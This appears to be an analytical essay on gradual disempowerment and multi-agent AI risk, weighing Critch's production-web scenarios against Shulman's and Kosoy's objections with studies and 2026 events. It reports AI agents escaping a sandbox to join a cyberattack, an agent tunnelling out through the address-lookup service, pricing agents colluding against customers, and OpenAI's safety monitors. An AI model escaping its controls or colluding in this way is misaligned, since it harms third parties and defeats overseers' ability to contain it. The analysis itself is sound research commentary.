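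The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the figure might settle at around 0.95, but only if everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same returns, paid the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses. If the rich save more or earn higher returns, inequality keeps widening.

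In the past, this process has tended to correct itself. Extra capital is less useful without more workers to use it, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Machines that need no workers would remove this correction. There is also some evidence that returns differ between large and small investors. Larger American university endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010, and the share of American corporate capital in private firms, which most small investors cannot buy into, rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

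Trammell and Patel use the same compounding as Christiano, but they ask where it ends rather than how long a small difference takes to matter. In their version, the future belongs to whoever started richest and has since been most patient. Most people would lose drastically in influence, but the winners would still be human. Critch's ending would also require the owners to lose control of their property or stop caring whether anyone survives.

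They also dispute the idea that people must lose political power when their work is no longer needed. Power can come from being able to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and a society could decide to keep it widely spread. They compare this to people going to the gym when their jobs no longer keep them fit. The hope is reasonable, but they don't say what the political equivalent of a gym would be, and they acknowledge that a government with robot soldiers could put down revolts much more easily.

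### The labour share so far

Trammell and Patel write that capital's share of income in rich countries has moved between about 20% and 40% over the long run. Labour has therefore kept most of the rest through two centuries of new machinery. Recent declines in labour's share have been modest and have not necessarily hurt workers. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

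Wages can rise while labour's share of output falls, because a wage is labour's share multiplied by output per worker. If a worker produces $100 an hour and receives 62% of it, the wage is $62. If automation raises output to $110 and lowers the share to 60%, the wage rises to $66. Autor and Kausik find that in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages, so they expect further automation to raise pay. They still expect the shift to cause serious social and political trouble.

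The data stop before chatbots, and the method assumes competitive markets. Still, the estimate gives a real example of wages being a poor warning sign, because they grew while labour's share of output shrank. That share is a better guide to bargaining power, but an incomplete one, because dockworkers who earn a tiny share of national income can still close a port.

Records of human supervision have a similar weakness. An AI company can count how many of its decisions a person still directs or approves. This count is a good measure of productivity because it shows how much work the machines can finish unaided. Measuring human influence would also require data on how often the person refuses, and whether the refusal stands when it costs the company money.

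### Letting a chatbot decide

The most direct evidence that people are handing over their judgement comes from private life. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had both co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They count a person as disempowered if their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against what they value.

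A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the ratings mostly measure the potential for harm, for example when the chatbot confirms a delusion or a user asks it to make moral decisions. The researchers looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user's later regret.

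| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about society and culture | about 5% |
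| The same, in conversations about software | under 1% |

In one pattern, users asked for romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent them word for word. Some later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me".

These rates are low, though the researchers point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in the severe category for beliefs. The measured rates of actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice don't always go back and tell the chatbot. More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one step of a human's, but on a four-step scale two ratings picked at random would do that 62.5% of the time.

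The trend in moderate or severe cases may matter more than how common they are. Among conversations where users left feedback, these cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not say why. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

Users gave a thumbs-up to these conversations more often than to others. This is the study's one real link to competition. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings could unintentionally push it towards taking over people's decisions, and a rival that didn't train on them might please its users less. But a thumbs-up is a quick reaction, and the study did not track whether those users stayed longer or paid more.

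The study also doesn't measure influence over institutions. Sharma and colleagues would count a woman as empowered if she understood her situation and acted on her own values, even if nothing she did made any difference in her country.

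## Would aligned AIs strike the bargains that people fail to strike?

The ten firms that dropped their check-ins would all have preferred a pact under which every firm kept them. If each firm had a capable AI system aligned with its board, those systems might arrange the pact. Vanessa Kosoy made a similar suggestion in the comments under Critch's 2021 post. She argued that once people can align one AI with one person, they can ask that AI to design systems that cooperate well, even if it isn't good at cooperating itself. She thought it plausible that solving alignment would also solve cooperation, but she wanted more research on the question.

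Another commenter expected several of Critch's automated chief executives to see the trouble coming. The commenter asked why one of them wouldn't propose a scheme to its board and then approach the other companies, many of which would be looking for something similar. Carl Shulman likewise expected aligned AI, once it was smart enough, to do the technical work on cooperation between machines. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI.

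Kosoy added that uncooperative systems have a reason to rebuild themselves as cooperative ones, even if they see only a small chance that their rivals will do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems are heading for a conflict in which each will lose 3.6 units. Either can give up 0.1 units to rebuild itself so that it holds back if its rival has also rebuilt and fights otherwise. If both rebuild, each avoids the loss of 3.6. If only one does, the conflict goes ahead and the one that rebuilt loses an extra 0.1. Rebuilding is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival will rebuild is above 0.1/3.6, or about 3%.

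This works only if each system can tell whether the other has really changed, because a system that fakes the change can attack a rival that is holding back. Critch thought transparency between institutions could help them cooperate, and cited theoretical work, including his own 2019 paper on programs that can read one another's code. But companies and armies have strong reasons to keep their code secret. People would have to relax that secrecy, or find a way to prove facts about a system without revealing everything in it.

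### Who checks the agreement?

Critch had rejected this kind of delegation in 2020, because it would leave people less able to check the AI's answers.

To see what there is to check, suppose the AI systems of two countries negotiate over a shared river and return with three draft treaties. The table gives each country's gain under each draft, compared with having no treaty.

| Treaty | Country A gains | Country B gains | Total | Product | Smaller gain |
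|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build one large dam | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Share a reservoir | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| Set equal quotas | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | 4.5 |

The dam, the reservoir and the quotas would each leave both countries better off than no agreement. A negotiator who wants the largest total gain chooses the dam. One who follows the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the gains, chooses the reservoir. One who wants to do the most for whichever country gains less chooses the quotas. An AI could recommend any of the three and give a respectable reason, and a minister who had never thought about such rules might not notice that the AI had applied one. Two perfectly loyal AIs could also reach a deadlock if country A's held out for the dam and country B's for the quotas.

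This is a good reason for people to study such rules before they need them, but a weaker reason to keep AI out of negotiations. People already sign contracts that only their lawyers could have written, and an aligned system could explain whom each rule favours. A treaty would be much harder to check if it had a million clauses, or if the parties had to agree within seconds.

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* objects instead that people want incompatible things, so AI systems loyal to them will too, and that these systems will act too fast for any existing human procedure to settle their disputes. It argues that no AI can act as the judge, because not everyone affected has accepted it and only democratic procedures can secure that acceptance. The point about speed is stronger than the point about acceptance. Companies already accept private arbitrators whom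 nobody elected, and dictatorships sign treaties, so people could also agree to use an AI mediator, though they would have to do so before the dispute began.

In a related discussion, one commenter suspected that enforcement is usually the harder part of cooperation. The terms of the ten firms' pact, for example, are obvious (everyone keeps the check-ins), but the firms have no way to punish one that cheats. AI systems could watch for cheating, but a court or regulator would still need the power to act on what they found.

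### Loyal systems that negotiate badly

Shulman expected aligned advisers to warn their governments before a disaster. Another commenter replied with a new version of Critch's *Flash War* in which nobody is disloyal. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems they wrongly believe to be excellent strategists. The systems threaten automatic retaliation and sincerely persuade the leaders that this is the best strategy. A malfunction then triggers the retaliation. Either the war moves too fast for the leaders to step in, or they decide their AI is still better placed to fight it than they are.

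Shulman doubted that leaders would give such complete and irreversible control to systems that were so incompetent, and thought that an AI powerful enough for the job should also be reasonably good at predicting the risk. The commenter was less sure, because leaders who had watched AI outperform people in many fields might assume that it was good at this one too. If they did judge its bargaining skill correctly, that might be only because researchers had already developed good tests of cooperation. This is a difficulty for Kosoy's proposal, because people need to know that AI is good at cooperating before they can safely leave cooperation to it, and finding out takes some of the research that delegation was supposed to make unnecessary.

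The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) likewise separates a system's loyalty from its ability to cooperate. A loyal system might lack the skill to cooperate, or misunderstand what its overseers want from a negotiation. For example, it might not know whether its government would rather lose a disputed island than risk a war over it.

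In the 2021 thread's example, two systems each give human values a weight of 0.9 and control of resources a weight of 0.1. Their situation looks less hopeless if they meet repeatedly. With the payoffs used earlier, a system that grabs resources alone gains 0.2, while each system loses 3.6 if both grab. Suppose each system holds back until the other grabs, and then grabs in every later round. A system that grabs first gains 0.2 once and loses 3.6 in each later round, so it does better by holding back if the chance of another round is above 1 in 19.

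The threat of retaliation cannot prevent conflict if the first grab cripples the victim. The commenter who devised the example thought the two systems might race to launch a military strike, which could leave both crippled or one in charge. The commenter considered a single winner acceptable because that system would still care mostly about human values.

The same commenter's solution is a system guided by human approval. Such a system would bargain using the same general ability that it uses for the rest of its planning, so very capable systems of this kind should not fail at obvious bargains. Today's language models fit the description only partly, since developers train them on automatically scored tasks as well as human judgements, but researchers can still test whether more capable models cooperate better.

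*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI systems into three types. *Miscoordination* happens when systems want the same thing and still fail to cooperate, like two cars that swerve the same way to avoid each other. *Conflict* happens when systems want different things and fail to cooperate, as when fishing fleets empty a lake. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, as when sellers cooperate to keep prices high. Greater skill at cooperating should reduce miscoordination and conflict but could make collusion worse.

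### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies miscoordination using a game in which cooperation should be easy. Ten agents, all copies of one model, play for 20 rounds. The researchers scatter 100 pieces of information among them and give each agent two tasks at a time, each of which requires four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Asking for a piece or sending one carries no penalty, and the sender keeps its copy. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asks, always sends and submits finished work at once completes about 204 tasks.

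The researchers also ran two variations. In one, a program made all the requests, so the models' main job was to help when asked. In the other, a program answered all the requests, so the models only had to ask for what they needed and hand in the work. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of the 204 that the simple program completed.

| Model | Normal game | Program makes the requests | Program answers them |
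|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could play the game, since it reached 95% when a program did the helping. When o3 had to do the helping itself, the group reached only 15%. Yadav and colleagues read the reasoning that the models wrote before acting and found that agents in the weak groups often chose to withhold information, although they gained nothing by it.

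The o3-mini result is harder to interpret. The model answered 95% of requests in the normal game, which doesn't look like withholding. The program probably makes many more requests than the model would, so o3-mini may have handled the volume badly.

More capable models did not do reliably better. The correlation between a model's rating on a popular chatbot leaderboard and its score in the game was only 0.16. But with only eight models, the data are also consistent with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. All eight models date from 2025, and today's models are far more capable.

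The failures were also fairly easy to fix. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of those that played badly. But someone first had to find out which problem a model had, which isn't possible from the normal score alone.

### Sharing a lake

Conflict is harder to avoid because each agent has its own interests. The best-known test is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. A group of agents fishes a lake for up to 12 months and talks between catches. In other versions, the agents share a pasture or pollute a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses the same arithmetic without the conversations. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish, the fish left after each month's catch double in number, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 units.

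Five agents can each safely take 10 units of fish a month from a lake that starts with 100, because the 50 that remain grow back to 100. After a year, each has caught 120. If one agent takes 11 a month and the rest still take 10, the months begin with 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 units, and the agents empty the lake in the sixth. If they divide the last fish in proportion to what they asked for, the greedy agent ends with about 63 and the others with about 57 each. An agent gains from taking one extra unit a month only if the others cut back to make room for it.

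According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the 2024 study sustained the resource, and most failures came from an inability to reason about long-term consequences. If so, more capable models should do better, as the argument about approval-guided systems predicts. An agent that depletes the resource also serves its own principal badly.

Evidence from *public goods games* points the other way. Suppose four players have $10 each, and any money they put into a common pot is doubled and shared equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with $20. If one player keeps the $10 while the others contribute everything, that player ends with $25 and the others with $15 each. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models played similar games in which they could also spend their own resources to reward or punish one another. Ordinary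 language models cooperated fairly consistently, mostly by using rewards. Models trained to reason at length before answering often cooperated less over time, and they tended to reason about their own gain when they failed to cooperate.

These results are compatible, because better reasoning should help cooperation when greedy agents end up worse off and may hurt it when they end up better off. A free rider in a public goods game may also be doing exactly what a selfish principal would want. Improving intent alignment could therefore reduce cooperation, unless the principals want their agents to cooperate. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes from such experiments that researchers should specify the environment in which agents interact rather than treat cooperation as a fixed property of a model.

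Researchers have also begun to vary who holds power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduces a game in which one agent may take everything left in the pool. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) lets groups choose leaders. It cites an earlier simulated colony in which less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping the colony alive, perhaps because they were better at forcing others to contribute. If that pattern holds more widely, some groups of AIs may keep the peace more through coercion than through good bargaining, and who controls the leader would matter a great deal.

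### Sellers that learn not to compete

In pricing experiments, AI agents strike a kind of bargain with each other at their customers' expense. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues, who had language models set prices for rival sellers over many rounds. Nobody told the models to collude, but prices and profits rose above the competitive level. The models tended to match their rivals' previous prices, and their written reasoning suggests they avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. Small changes in the instructions strongly affected how high prices went.

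The same kind of threat could keep the two resource-grabbing systems at peace. In a textbook market with identical goods, a seller who undercuts the others wins every customer for one round, and then all of them compete until nobody makes a profit. With *n* sellers, keeping prices high pays only if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/*n*, so collusion gets harder as sellers are added. The table compares this threshold with the price increases that *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports among patient language-model sellers, meaning ones that care a lot about future profit.

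| Sellers | Textbook threshold | Price increase in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 22% |
| 3 | 67% | 36% |
| 4 | 75% | 11% |
| 5 | 80% | 3% |

The pattern matches the theory, except for the rise between two sellers and three. The same study found that collusion broke down when language models competed against an older kind of pricing algorithm, which learns by trial and error and could not interpret their signals.

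Using models from different companies might also prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with the cheapest models from four providers. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. Sellers in all-Claude and all-Gemini markets captured 72% to 79% of the extra profit a monopolist would earn. Those in all-DeepSeek markets captured 24%, and those in all-GPT markets captured none.

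The GPT result is bad for customers because those sellers drifted to prices even higher than a monopolist would charge, and lost sales as a result. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and markets that included it were more collusive than the single-model markets they were built from. Claude followed its rivals' prices down, so including it made markets less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

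Each of these agents could be serving its own seller faithfully, so better intent alignment alone would not protect the customers. Critch had suggested that competing companies' systems would succeed in agreeing on simple aims but fail on complicated ones, such as preserving human values. The experiments add an example his argument lacked of agreement on a simple aim, since a price is a single number that every seller can see. They don't show that agreements on complicated aims would fail, because the games gave the agents nothing complicated to agree on.

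Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) simulated a market in which some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses. The best models came close to the optimal outcome when the search for sellers worked ideally, but results became much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, so replying quickly could help a business more than making a good offer. A business in such a market gains by removing anything that delays its replies, including human review. The boards in Critch's story dropped their check-ins under similar pressure.

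### Safe alone, unsafe together

Companies usually test a model's safety by having one copy talk to one user. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) studied teams of models working towards business goals, in settings not designed to get around the models' safety training. It found that the teams were more effective than single agents but less aligned.

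*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) takes the behaviour of a single, fully informed agent as its standard, and suggests that a team can match it if its members know the safety goals of the whole system and have the authority to pursue them. Otherwise, a team could sell a dangerous medicine even though each member behaves well by its own standards. The agent that writes the advertisements may never hear about a side effect, and the agent that finds it may have no power to stop the launch.

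Giving agents information and authority is practical when one company runs them all, but much harder between rivals. A bank, for example, will not let a competitor's AI halt its trades. This remedy therefore helps most with single/multi delegation and least with the multi/multi delegation that worried Critch.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) goes further and argues that who speaks to whom, and in what order, can matter more than how well each model is aligned. Its evidence includes cases where all the agents were told to follow the same standards, but changing their speaking order dramatically changed the outcome. This supports testing whole systems, but alignment still matters because authority to stop a dangerous launch is useful only if the agent that holds it would use it.

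Agents may also form teams that nobody planned. Gradient Institute, the Australian research organisation behind *Scaling Sameness*, also reported in 2026 that agents inside leading AI laboratories had found one another and begun to work together, although each was meant to work alone.

*Scaling Sameness* is mainly about a different danger, which is that copies of one model, or models with similar training, may all make the same mistake. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a design. All three will miss a given fault one time in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they are copies that overlook the same things. When the copies all miss a fault, their agreement looks like strong confirmation that the design is sound.

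Gradient Institute cites a study of over 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, so buying reviewers from several leading companies may provide less protection than it seems. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often two models get the same question wrong, which a company would also need to know before relying on them to check each other.

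Similar AIs do not necessarily cooperate well. Every group in Yadav and colleagues' main experiment consisted of ten copies of one model, and some groups did very badly.

### From a few agents to an economy

Most of these games have only a few players. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which runs GovSim with newer models such as GPT-4.1, uses groups of three and five. In a small group, an agent can notice who cheated and retaliate. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that reputation and tit-for-tat are harder to use in games with many players. If one of 500 boats overfishes and the rest respond by overfishing too, they punish one another along with the cheat. Small games may therefore make cooperation and collusion look easier than they would be in a large market.

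In other respects the games are harder than real life, because they leave out most of what people use to keep agreements. Fishing agents in GovSim can make promises but cannot sign legally enforceable contracts. The sellers in Lee's market face no competition authority. An agent that sees a disaster coming has no board or government to warn, although Kosoy's side of the argument relies on aligned AI giving such warnings.

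The games also don't have several owners in the full sense, because one research team writes every agent's instructions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort real systems by how far the agents answer to a common authority. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may accept a common set of rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. With each step, any single organisation can apply fewer of the controls by itself.

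An experiment would match Critch's story more closely if each agent served a different company, could consult that company's board but would be slowed down by doing so, and could sign enforceable contracts with its rivals. Researchers could then see whether the agents used those contracts to keep the boards involved or to keep prices high.

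## Would companies and governments stop a race they could see?

The agents in those games had no government to warn, but Carl Shulman's argument in the comments under Critch's 2021 post depends on such warnings. He thought a few governments had the power to stop the kind of race Critch described, and that honest AI advisers would give their leaders a strong reason to use it by warning them that the race threatened their own survival.

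### A few powers with the means and the motive

Shulman started with the size of the largest economies. The United States produced more than $20 trillion a year, or more than $40 trillion together with its NATO allies and Japan, and China produced more than $14 trillion. He put the world economy at over $130 trillion, which would give China and the US-led bloc a little over 40% of it. But he appears to have mixed two measures. He seems to have used market exchange rates for the countries, and at those rates the world economy was only about $85 trillion in 2020. That puts their share above 60%, which helps his argument. AI and computing were even more concentrated.

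The leading powers regulate companies and have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. Shulman supposed that each has superintelligent advisers, aligned well enough not to lie blatantly about an approaching extermination. These advisers would tell a president that war, or a foreign haven for unregulated AI, was likely to kill the country's leaders along with everyone else. They would also help catch a company whose systems were trying to overthrow the government. The leading powers would be few enough to bargain with each other, and each could give up a lot of efficiency and still stay ahead of smaller countries.

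Shulman thought leaders would act more as they do on nuclear war than on climate change. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and people not yet born, whereas a leader who avoids a nuclear war also saves their own life.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Two powers are racing to build AI, and if either keeps racing, there is some chance that everyone dies. A leader values winning the race at 5 and everyone's death at −100. Suppose the rival has stopped. If the leader puts the chance of disaster at 20%, continuing to race is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 100 = −16, so the leader does better to stop too. At 1%, continuing is worth about +4. The break-even point is just under 5%.

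A leader who believes the 20% figure would keep a pact even if nobody punished cheating, whereas each of the ten firms always gained by dropping its check-ins. But if the rival keeps racing, that leader may race too, because stopping alone leaves the danger in place and lets the rival win. So Shulman's argument depends on leaders who believe the warning and can tell whether the other side has stopped.

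Sammy Martin had drawn the same comparison with nuclear war in his work on takeover scenarios. He thought it unrealistic that people would deploy very powerful AI after a series of worsening accidents. He likened this to an alternative history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where they offered a temporary advantage, and destroyed each other in the 1950s. The actual Cold War had many near misses but no nuclear war, and Martin, following the researcher Anders Sandberg, took this as a sign of strong pressure away from the worst outcome. It could also have been luck, since people can look back on near misses only if they survived them.

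Shulman said his argument would fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers, in AI itself or in weapons of mass destruction, before the superpowers could prevent it.

### Critch's odds

Critch asked Shulman whether he meant that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom on human control of AI, and if so, how confident he was. Critch himself saw at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would progressively give up control over their technology, and over how safe its economic activity is for people, until humanity died out without having chosen to. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most.

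Both estimates had fallen significantly in about three years. Critch credited computer scientists, who had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes, and governments, which were pressing the technology industry to accept regulation. But by 2024 he gave a 50% probability to industrial dehumanization, a similar slow process, though he defined it differently.

Shulman accepted that the two countries could destroy the world by knowingly running enormous risks, even with aligned advisers. He thought this unlikely but did not give a percentage. His main claim was that it was very hard to see how the production web, with its competing boards, could end in extinction unless companies and governments had both failed badly to align their own AI. He agreed that competition was the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, but he expected reasonably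 good alignment to remove a large majority of the risk.

Shulman's and Critch's forecasts were not far apart, since someone who thinks the great powers "likely wouldn't" wreck the world can still allow a 10% chance that they will. They differed more over how to reduce that chance. Shulman looked to AI that tells its owner the truth. Critch wanted research on how rivals reach agreements, because he doubted that knowing about a danger would be enough.

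### Honest advice that is wrong

In the revised *Flash War*, overconfident military AIs mislead their leaders in good faith, so the leaders don't get a reliable warning. The commenter who presented this scenario to Shulman added that neither side would be sure how long the other was prepared to fight, so the machines might go on until humanity was extinct or civilisation had collapsed beyond recovery.

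Shulman granted that bargaining could still fail and lead to mutual destruction, but he thought this should not be very surprising, because a capable adviser would have given well-calibrated odds of it. The commenter answered that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before, and that competition would make governments eager to deploy the systems before testing them properly.

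Accurate estimates of the risk may not be enough either. Suppose an adviser correctly reports that automatic retaliation carries a 2% chance of a ruinous war each year, and that switching it off would leave the country exposed to an attack now. A president with four years in office might accept the 2%. If every successor does the same, the chance of a ruinous war within 35 years is about even. Shulman conceded that this kind of knowing risk-taking was possible.

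### The record of 2026

The events of 2026 are a limited test of Shulman's argument, because nobody yet has advisers like those he imagined and no government believes its own leaders are about to die. But the events do show whether companies and governments that have seen some danger will accept a disadvantage that their rivals avoid.

| Step | Did anyone accept a cost that rivals did not share? | What binds it? |
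|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two training pauses, July to October | Yes, in lost time and extra computing | OpenAI's own policy, which it can change |
| White House accord of September, with deadlines set in December | No, all six companies make the same promises | Nothing in law |
| Anthropic's delay and waiting period, November | Yes, some weeks of lost time | Anthropic's word |
| OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability, November | Not yet | Nothing until rivals agree |
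| President Trump's statements on regulation, November | No | Nothing |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons, November | No | Governments have not decided whether the rules will bind them |
| Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command, planned for 2027 | No, it is meant to strengthen one side | No limit to enforce |

### OpenAI stops twice

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their *sandbox*, a closed test environment. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down.

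OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives one reason for caution as early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. At that point, the largest training run it had planned was still on hold. The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

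OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, an alignment tax that OpenAI chose to accept. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not pass the cost on to customers, and that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

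On 20 September an agent got around its restrictions again. It had no internet access, but it could use the service that looks up website addresses, and it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through it. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the fix. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

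These pauses count against the bleakest reading of Critch's stories, in which a firm that slows down loses its place. OpenAI slowed down and was still among the leaders in November. But its systems had just attacked another company, so it also had lawsuits, regulators and its reputation to think about. The pauses lasted weeks, and each ended when OpenAI judged its repairs good enough.

The months before the attack give Shulman's view less support. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings came from people, and executives may find it easier to dismiss a warning from an employee than one from a superintelligent adviser with a good record. Still, the company acted only after the accident,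 which would be too late if the accident caused extinction.

### Anthropic's fourteen days

By September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had changed his mind about the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom.

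In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would act on its own to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's reasons, quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), were to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects it from theft. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of foresight than OpenAI's pauses.

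The delays are short. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the wait Anthropic has adopted. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) returns to his earlier comparison of Amodei's plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe thing is to stop. After seeing the figures, he writes that he should have described the driver as slowing only to 85.

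Häggström supposes, for argument's sake, that self-improvement takes six more generations of models to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total, while the wait that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures are upper limits, because the company can continue its research with the previous model during each wait.

The gap between 14 days and 60 days is roughly what Critch's account of competition predicts. A company will accept a small loss alone but wants a law before it accepts a large one, because a law would impose the same loss on its rivals. Investors did not seem to mind the small loss. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's share price is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

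*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how one company's restraint might spread, in what Amodei calls a "race to the top". He says he asks each new employee who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This control loop is like the one in the production web, but it pushes towards safety. It should work best for practices that cost a company less than losing good staff. Amodei offers no figures, and he also accepts that a race to the bottom is "very real".

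He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and partly because he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the two-power example, he resembles a leader who sees the danger but thinks that, with care, the chance of disaster is low enough to keep going.

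### An accord with deadlines

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by each company's board, and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

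The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The stated purpose of the controls, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, includes ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents had accessed systems in unexpected ways in July.

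Critch had named competition law as one obstacle to a deal between automated companies. A government can ease that worry by bringing the rivals together, as it did here. Because all six companies make the same promises, none falls behind the others by keeping them. But the accord has nothing like the levy that kept the ten firms honest. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. The promises also don't require anyone to train models more slowly.

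### A limit that rivals could check

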